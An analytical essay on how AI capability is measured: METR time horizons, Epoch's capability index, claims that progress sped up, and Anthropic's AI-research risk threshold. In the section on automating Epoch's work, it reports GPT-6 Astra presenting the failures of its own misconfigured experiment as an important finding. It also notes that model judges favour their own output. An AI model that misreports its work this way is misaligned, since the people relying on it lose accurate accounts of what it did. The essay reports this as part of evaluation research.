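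There is no obvious reason why the curve relating score to capability should have the same shape on every benchmark. If half of a benchmark's tasks had a difficulty of 120 on the index and half had 160, all with a slope of 0.3, a model at 130 would score 48%, one at 150 would score 52%, and one at 170 would score 98%. Both steps are 20 points, but converting the scores with a single logistic curve would make the second about 19 times as large as the first. METR's tasks have a milder version of this problem in the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

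Analysts can partly test the assumption by taking several benchmarks that cover the same wide range of models and checking whether one version of the capability scale makes all their curves logistic. If one does, that would be evidence about distances on the scale. The test would be weak at present because most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks, and few benchmarks are informative over a wide range.

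### Why time horizons grow exponentially

The index rises in a roughly straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same trend on different scales. On METR's tasks, the time horizon doubles with each gain of about 6 percentage points in the average score.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes average scores and horizons from METR's original set of tasks:

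| Model | Average score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10% | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 21% | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 36% | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 48% | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 56 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The spacing of the tasks largely explains the 6-point figure. The tasks span about 17 doublings of human time, so if METR had spread them evenly, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. An agent whose horizon doubled would solve about another 6% of the suite.

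The exponential growth is still a finding, because METR measured human times separately from the agents' results. Lewis suggests that it reflects how people work rather than how AI improves. As tasks get harder for someone, the time they need may grow by multiplication:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty of task − ability of person).

Studies of human response times support this pattern, and so does the large gap between contractors' and maintainers' times on METR's own software issues. If the formula is right, an AI system's time horizon will grow exponentially as the system improves by equal steps of difficulty.

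On METR's newer tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute step between them would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis considers this absurd for a minor version change.

The example relies on an uncertain measurement. With METR's lower estimate, from its private tasks alone, the step would be only about half as large as all earlier progress. But the earlier step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 has the same problem, because it raised the horizon from 114 to 289 minutes on the original tasks.

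On a logarithmic scale, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much more ordinary. It is 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the 6.2 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The ratio is the same on the ECI, where the steps are 5 points and 24 points.

Taking logarithms does not settle every comparison. The next table compares the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The first three rows use METR's original results, with davinci-002 used in place of GPT-3.

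| Measure | Second step relative to the first |
|---|---|
| Time horizon in minutes | 25 times as large |
| METR's average score | 1.7 times as large |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 0.9 times as large |
| Capability in the 2025 paper | Possibly twice as large |
| Many users' impressions | Smaller |

Ho and colleagues noticed the mismatch between the last two rows. They suggest either that GPT-5 seemed less impressive because so many good models came out between it and GPT-4, or that the estimates for early models are unreliable. Lewis thinks no explanation is needed, because the distances come from modelling assumptions and don't have to match anyone's sense of progress.

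### Which claims need equal steps

Many uses of these scales don't depend on the distances at all.

| Claim | What the scale must provide |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-6 Astra | Order |
| Open models reach the leaders' level several months later | Order, plus release dates |
| The step to GPT-5 was larger than the step to GPT-4 | Equal steps |
| Capability has grown faster since 2024 | Equal steps |
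| One model is twice as capable as another | Equal steps and a natural zero |

One way to express the gap between two models is to find when the leading models first reached the weaker model's level, because stretching the scale doesn't change that date.

A forecast of when time horizons will reach a month requires the trend to continue, but it does not require equal steps on the scale to be equal steps in capability. The same curve gives the same date whether the analyst plots it in hours or in logarithms of hours. But a straight line on one chart is curved on the other, so the choice of scale affects forecasts made by extending a straight line.

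Claims about METR's doubling time also don't require equal steps on the scale to represent equal gains in capability. The claim that the horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven is about hours of work on certain tasks, and it is correct if the human times are. Equal steps are needed only to conclude that capability itself is growing faster, because that conclusion depends on the scale. Measured in hours, for example, growth accelerates even when the doubling time is constant.

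### Replies to the argument

Time has an advantage as a unit because employers pay for work by the hour. Someone interested in how much work an agent can take over might reasonably value a doubled horizon twice as much. Lewis replies that an agent that can do eight-hour tasks can't necessarily do a day's work. As horizons rose from about one hour to five during 2025 and 2026, the measured effect of AI on software engineers' productivity in METR's studies went from a 20% loss to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats. Output clearly didn't rise fivefold along with the horizon.

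Lewis considers money the least bad measure. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, even if it doesn't show how much more capable the model is. This measure suits questions about economic effects, but revenue and employment also depend on prices, competition and how quickly companies adopt the technology.

Another reply is that a Rasch scale has a real unit, since each step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The ECI lacks this property because its benchmarks have different slopes. A gain of ten index points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. METR's results come closer to having this property, since a single slope for all agents predicts them best. With METR's average slope of 0.6, each doubling of an agent's horizon multiplies its odds by about 1.8 on any task, apart from irregularities in how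 human time relates to difficulty.

Lewis accepts that such steps can be equal but points out that they measure the odds of passing tests. Suppose Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and both keep applying for the same jobs. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose Bob almost as often. The odds differ greatly between the two employers, though neither applicant's productivity has changed.

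The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a related puzzle. If every task had a sharp threshold, with all models above it succeeding and all models below it failing, the results would give an order but no distances. The distances on a Rasch scale therefore depend on test-takers sometimes failing easy tasks and passing hard ones, and it seems odd that these distances should disappear as the tasks become more precise. One possible answer, which Lewis notes, is that a sharp threshold gives only a yes or no, while a gradual curve also shows how likely success is.

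Even if the argument is right, some judgements about distance aren't arbitrary. Lewis thinks people can often compare large gaps without a proper scale. For example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, but the United States is further ahead of North Korea, even though nobody has a natural unit of democracy. Similarly, a large enough change in the pace of AI progress might be visible on any sensible scale.

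### The speed-up of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of progress by fitting a line with one bend to the best capability scores over time. The bend fell in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units (about 8 index points) a year before then and by 0.689 units (about 16 points) a year afterward. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold change they had set as their threshold.

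Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The bend again fell in April 2024, and growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Only 17 of the models had set a new record, so the estimate is quite uncertain. The 90% intervals are 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend. In about 80% of Epoch AI's resamples, the bent line scored better than a straight one on the stricter of two criteria that penalise extra parameters. METR's time horizons showed a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

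Such a bend deserves more trust if the method rarely finds one by mistake. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data. In a typical simulation, they created 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over ten years, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and doubled the rate of capability growth at the start of 2027. The benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady pace. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months if the acceleration applied to all models.

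Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the change did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. When all models accelerated, detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter did.

But the method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on noise and the length of the record. Even if the method catches every real acceleration, an alarm should raise someone's confidence that one has occurred from 50% to only about 72%, or from 20% to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which also seems wise for any company whose safety policy has a threshold for faster progress.

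Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and comparing how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. Three of the four measures showed acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, based on a newer version of WeirdML, did not.

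Two lines best fit the three measures that sped up, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate. It also warns that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning. Other abilities may not have sped up.

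Reasoning models probably can't explain the whole change. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best score among non-reasoning models rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and February 2024, then 11 points over the next year. It rose 3.5 of those 11 points by June 2024, three months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way, so the earlier pause may be partly an error in that estimate. But METR's newer tasks show a similar pause, with the two 2023 versions of GPT-4 level on them.

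The claim that models struggled to surpass GPT-4 for about a year is about how models rank, so it doesn't depend on the link function. However, the size of the later speed-up does depend on it. If each index point above 127, roughly the level of the best models in April 2024, represented only about half as much capability as a point below it, progress would have been steady.

If progress were steady, the improvement over the two years from GPT-3.5 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo would roughly equal the improvement over the next two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 Pro. On the index, the first step is about 9 points and the second is about 34. Many people would probably agree that the second was larger, but their impressions of the steps to GPT-4 and GPT-5 show that such judgements can disagree with the index.

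### New tests for new models

Another explanation for the speed-up, from Lewis, is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. The fitted slopes of these new benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch's older method puts on large values.

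Steeper curves do not exaggerate progress if their slopes are estimated correctly. A rise from 27% to 73% counts as 20 index points at a slope of 0.1 and as 10 points at a slope of 0.2. But when scores on a new benchmark rise quickly, the fit has to divide the rise between more capable models and a steep curve. Only models with results on other benchmarks provide evidence for that split. If the new benchmark measures exactly the skills that the newest models have improved at, the fit may make the curve steeper and also overstate the models' general capability.

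*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the four-ability version of the index described above, somewhat supports the idea that the tests changed in kind, since it put older question-answering tests and agentic tests on separate axes. The WeirdML result also fits, because that test has a shallow slope and uses one set of problems throughout. But another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

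Lewis calls the evidence from slopes "far from conclusive". The same pattern would appear if newer benchmarks really were steeper and the index had handled them correctly. Older tests could also have shallow fitted curves because most models in the data now score close to the maximum on them.

A similar change may have affected METR's measurements. Roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single-step SWAA tasks, and most of the rest come from HCAST. A task with many steps magnifies small improvements. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 98% to 99%, its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 61%. Success on HCAST should therefore rise more sharply with capability than success on SWAA, and steady progress could look like a speed-up when agents move from SWAA to HCAST. Lewis finds a bend in the average scores near this transition.

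The different slopes would also explain why counting Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes lowered its time horizon, because the fitted curve could then follow the steeper HCAST results.

The join does not explain the timing very well. GPT-4's horizon was already well beyond the longest SWAA task in March 2023, a year before the bend in the index and more than a year before the bend in METR's horizons. The flat stretch in METR's tasks could have briefly sped up growth as agents passed through it, but it can't explain why horizons were still growing so fast in late 2026.

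Some speed-up in mathematics and programming seems likely, since it appears in several measures and continued well after 2024. The evidence that the pace doubled is much weaker, and there is little evidence about other kinds of work.

### Data that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from testing models from 2022 to 2026 on one fixed set of tasks, with the same scaffold and enough easy and hard tasks to give every model an informative score. If the speed-up comes from the choice of tests, it should shrink or disappear on this fixed set. A real and general speed-up should appear in mathematics and coding, and also in subjects that developers have not targeted.

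Analysts could also estimate growth separately from benchmarks made before and after 2024. Lewis did not try this because smaller sets of benchmarks would give noisier results, so if a bend disappeared, the results might just be too noisy to show it. Running more old models on new benchmarks would help, especially benchmarks where they score well above zero.

An analyst could run a first test on METR's existing data by giving SWAA and HCAST separate slopes, refitting all the horizons and checking whether the 2024 speed-up remains. METR could also build single-step and multi-step tasks that take people the same amount of time, between about 30 seconds and 10 minutes. If success rose much faster with capability on the multi-step tasks, part of the speed-up could come from joining the two suites.

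The published simulations varied only the difficulty of the benchmarks over time, but they are also easy to extend. Researchers could simulate steady growth in general capability while new benchmarks become steeper and increasingly reward one skill that is improving quickly. If the method then often produced a speed-up close to 1.95-fold, the bend in April 2024 would be weak evidence that general progress had accelerated.

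## Whether the scales hold for autonomy and AI research tasks

Companies and evaluators use capability scales to help judge whether agents might cause harm while working unsupervised for long periods, and whether they might speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that help assess autonomy-related risks, but its time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so an agent may need only an hour or two to complete a task that takes a person eight hours.

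METR's tasks, like most of the benchmarks in the ECI, have a clear goal and a result that software can check, but much of AI research has neither. Someone choosing a research direction has to decide what would count as progress and may wait months to learn whether the choice was right. An experiment may be too expensive to repeat until it works, and other people then have to judge whether the result is worth anything. Such work is also harder to train for because, according to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

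A scale built from checkable tasks could overstate how well agents do research. It can cover both checkable tasks and research only if success means something comparable in each, tasks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for all agents, one ability largely determines the results, and enough agents have attempted both.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't usable

METR's *Research Update* (2025) is an early comparison of automatic scoring with human review. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts (95% confidence interval of ±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none of the code could be merged as it was.

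| Problem | Code that failed the tests (11 attempts) | Code that passed (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

The code that passed the tests had about as many problems as the code that failed, apart from problems with the main function, which the tests were designed to check. Four attempts are too few to establish this firmly, but they show no sign that the passing code was better documented or tidier.

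The time horizon depends heavily on the success rule. With METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling, a 38% success rate on tasks of 1.3 hours converts to a horizon of about 44 minutes. A rate of zero can't be converted, but an agent with a true success rate of 18% would fail all 15 reviews about 5% of the time, and 18% converts to about 14 minutes. Requiring usable code therefore probably shortened the horizon by a factor of at least three.

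METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the code that had passed the tests, a third of the time the original work took, so the code still had some value. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic scaffold. The figures are too old to describe current agents, but the difference between passing tests and producing usable work still matters for linking.

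A stricter rule would do little harm if it affected every agent equally, but agents can get better at passing tests without getting better at the other things that make code usable. Suppose an agent's pass rate rises from 80% to 95%, and 30% of the code that passes is usable both before and after. The share of its attempts that produce usable code rises only from 24% to 28.5%. At a slope of 0.6, the horizon based on tests grows sixfold, while the horizon based on usable code grows by 30%.

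In 2025, METR thought agents might be improving at documentation and code quality about as fast as at core functionality, but from a lower level. If so, forecasts based on automatic scoring would get the rate of improvement right but expect agents to reach a given level of capability too early. Checking this requires people to review the work of several generations of agents on the same tasks.

### Where to put the pass mark

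Research problems often have no natural point of success, because a training method can always be faster and an experiment more informative. In a July note on measures of model ability, METR (2026) observes that evaluators often convert scores on such problems to pass or fail by setting the pass mark at what a fixed amount of human effort achieves. An agent that matches six hours of human work then passes if the mark is four hours and fails if it is eight.

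Among the measures in the note is one that needs no pass mark. Let U(s, x) be how well off a user is with a result of score s after spending x, and let s_A(x) be the score that agent A reaches for that spending. The agent's value is the sum of money v that satisfies

U(0, −v) = the largest value of U(s_A(x), x) for any spending x ≥ 0.

In other words, v is the payment that would make someone with no result as well off as someone using the agent in the best way. An agent that produces a rough but useful draft gets some credit, and one that needs a lot of computing power gets less. This removes the arbitrary pass mark but makes the result depend on the user's preferences. Someone has to decide what a mediocre research plan is worth, and two laboratories could reasonably disagree.

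### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the results, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

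Ranking such tasks by how long they take people probably puts them in the wrong order. A person may need only minutes to score a philosophical argument but many hours to make a program run faster. A scale based on time would rate scoring the argument as far easier, yet that is the task on which models do worse than people. METR had seen a milder form of this problem when Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which resemble everyday work more than a tidy exercise.

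Messiness that affected all tasks equally would leave the doubling time unchanged, as would a constant error in the human times. But messiness probably increases with task length, since a project of several months usually involves more people, more changes of plan and less certain goals than an afternoon of programming. If so, a trend measured on clean tasks would overstate how fast agents are progressing towards long projects.

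METR expects agents' time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If horizons on all these tasks grew at the recent pace of about tenfold a year, agents would reach a given horizon about three years later on tasks where their horizons are a thousand times shorter.

An item response model avoids part of this problem, because it can rate the philosophical arguments as harder than the programming tasks even though people finish the arguments sooner. But it still requires the order of difficulty to be similar for all agents. If each new generation improved greatly at programming and hardly at all at judging arguments, the difficulty gap between the two kinds of task would keep growing, and no fixed set of task difficulties would fit both old and new agents.

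The evaluation-design task can't yet show whether this is happening, because every design failed and one that came close gets the same result as nonsense. Graded ratings would be more informative, especially if METR's researchers also rated designs by people without knowing who or what had produced each one.

### Doing the work of Epoch's staff

Epoch AI tested models on work that its own employees do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) compared models' output with requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Epoch AI's October newsletter. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

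Hong and colleagues warn that a 65% score does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may be meeting the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check that the experiment had run and produced a report could easily have missed the error.

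The test was repeated in November with newer models. Hong reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two scored about the same on the ECI. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

The 17-point gap is some evidence against using a single ability to predict this kind of work, though it is less decisive than it looks. Scores of 82% and 65% differ by 0.9 in log-odds. That difference corresponds to about 4 points on the ECI if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, which is within the uncertainty expected for models at this level, but to about 11 points if its slope is as shallow as WeirdML's, which would be much harder to reconcile with a tie on the ECI.

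Chance also matters with so few tasks. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points, and a 17-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the standard error would be about 9, and the evidence for a real difference would be borderline.

The changes over time support the same conclusion. Between the two rounds, OpenAI's leading model gained about 5 points on the ECI but did not improve on Epoch's work tasks, while Anthropic's leading Fable model gained about 8 points on the index and 17 percentage points on the tasks. This comparison assumes that Epoch used the same tasks and equally strict graders both times. In the October figures, models with similar totals already had different strengths. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on the mathematics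 version of the ECI but 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 had 167.

The pass mark also determines whether scores differ at all. Under a strict pass-or-fail rule, all six models in the November test would have scored zero. Two Claude models would have scored above zero with a lower pass mark, because they analysed a data center as well as a contractor would.

Removing tasks has a similar effect. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been 68% instead of 65%. Replacing solved tasks keeps a test useful for the best models, but evaluators need to keep some of the old ones to measure progress.

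### The cost of enough shared results

Six models and 11 tasks give only 66 combinations, and people had to grade the work. Even where software does most of the scoring, METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because people have to check suspicious successes. METR warns readers not to treat its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. Tests of judgment will probably have far fewer results than ordinary benchmarks for some time.

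Human graders also bring a new source of error, because some are stricter than others. Psychometricians add a term for this to the Rasch model:

log-odds of success = C − D − R,

where C and D are capability and difficulty, as before, and R is the grader's strictness. If one group of graders is a unit stricter than another, an agent with a 50% chance of acceptance from the second group has only a 27% chance from the first.

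If METR's researchers grade only METR's tasks and Epoch's employees grade only Epoch's, nobody can tell whether lower scores on one suite come from harder tasks or stricter graders. The two organisations could solve this by grading a sample of each other's results. They would also need to test several of the same models, but exchanging a few dozen results would be enough to show whether their grading standards are far apart.

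Automated graders would make testing much cheaper, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index also accepted nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did. A judge that was equally lenient towards every agent would not change the ranking, but one that prefers work like its own favours some agents over others.

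### Anthropic's internal index

Companies already use these methods to assess risk. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for an internal index, AECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, while most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two sets, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with ECI scores.

With internal benchmarks, Anthropic can write harder tests when its models do too well on public ones, and it can choose tests that resemble its own research. But outsiders can't check the quality of these internal benchmarks, and errors in benchmarks are common. When Epoch AI reviewed several public benchmarks in October, it verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge four others.

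Anthropic looks for acceleration in the trend of its index and in other data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence: internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used its models.

METR (2026) judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it.

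This objection matters because agents could speed up research substantially without taking over any of the work that needs judgment. Suppose well-specified work takes up 60% of research time, and agents make it five times as fast. It then takes 12% of the original time, while the remaining 40% takes as long as before, so the project is finished in 52% of the time, or 1.9 times as fast. If agents did the well-specified work instantly, research would be 2.5 times as fast, and any further speed-up would require progress on the rest. Poor results on judgment tasks are therefore evidence against full automation, but they don't rule out a doubling of the pace.

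### A faster trend or a single jump

Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence of the cause. More computing power or staff could also have contributed.

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. Suppose capability grows steadily by 15 points a year, plus one jump of 9 points midway through the year being studied. If models are spread evenly over that year, a straight line fitted to their scores rises by about 28.5 points, or 1.9 times the steady pace. Anthropic's Mythos models, which were larger than its earlier Opus models, could have caused such a jump.

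METR considered a jump with no change in the later trend and argued against it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that an intermediate possibility, a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data quite well.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. At the faster trend of 29 points a year that dprkay reads from the graph, scores would rise 58 points in two years. The earlier pace would have been about 15 points a year, and 1.63 times that is about 25, which would add 50 points in two years. If Anthropic's next few models continue at 29 points a year, the jump explanation becomes less plausible.

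Like the 2024 speed-up, the 1.9 figure depends on the choice of tests and on the assumption that steps on the scale are equal. Anthropic could check the effect of newer tests by recalculating the figure using only benchmarks it had created by October 2025, if enough of them are still hard for its latest models.

### A threshold at twice the pace

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In August, the public version of the company's risk report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from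 the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

No estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the standard deviation were about 20%, an estimate of 1.97 would mean a 47% chance that the true factor was above 2, and an estimate of 1.9 would mean a 40% chance. A company that waits until its best estimate passes the threshold accepts roughly even odds of having crossed it already. If the purpose is early warning, it makes more sense to act once the probability of having crossed the threshold reaches a stated level, such as 20%.

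METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A few days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models.

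Published figures do little to settle whether the scales hold for autonomy and AI research tasks. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Most of the METR staff involved thought that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which is a narrower claim than a doubling in the speed of all AI research.

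### Connecting company indices to public ones

Outsiders can make a rough comparison using Anthropic's public models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has an ECI of 150, and Claude Fable 5.2, released almost a year later, has 174. That is a gain of about 25 points a year, 1.6 times the 15.5 points a year that Epoch AI estimated for leading models between April 2024 and December 2025.

The result depends heavily on which model the comparison ends with. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index in October with GPT-6 Astra, whose score was 169 a few weeks later. Ending with Opus 5.5 at that score gives about 21 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier pace. Both ratios are below METR's 1.9, but METR also had data on unreleased models, and the ECI scores come from different refits. The public data support some acceleration at Anthropic but don't show that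 the pace doubled.

A proper link would use models with scores on both indices. Two such models are enough to set the zero and the unit, and more would show whether a straight line converts one index into the other. METR's graph includes several public Claude models, so an outsider could attempt this now. The conversion would be least reliable for unreleased models, which may score above all the models used to make it. It would also apply only to Claude. If Claude models are unusually good at Anthropic's internal tests, using the same line to convert a rival's ECI would overestimate that rival's performance on them.

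Google DeepMind also has an internal capability index. According to an October 2026 Decrypt story, the index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Epoch AI gives that model an ECI of 166. Even with the model's exact score on Google's index, one shared model would not be enough to determine both the zero and the unit for converting between the two indexes.

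The two companies' conclusions can't be compared directly either. Anthropic's index may have sped up because its models improved faster, because its benchmarks test different skills, or because Anthropic counts a larger model as part of the trend while Google would treat it as an exception. Naam's comparison of benchmark-based horizons with internal work also can't replace a link between scales, because the companies' tasks are not the ones used to produce the public scores.

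Anthropic and Google could publish index scores for five or six public models, along with the share of each index that comes from coding, mathematics and research tasks. They could also let METR run a sample of the private benchmarks on rivals' public models. These steps would connect the scales without revealing the benchmark questions or any unreleased model's scores. For work that requires judgment, METR would need to grade the results of several companies' models itself, without knowing which model produced each result.
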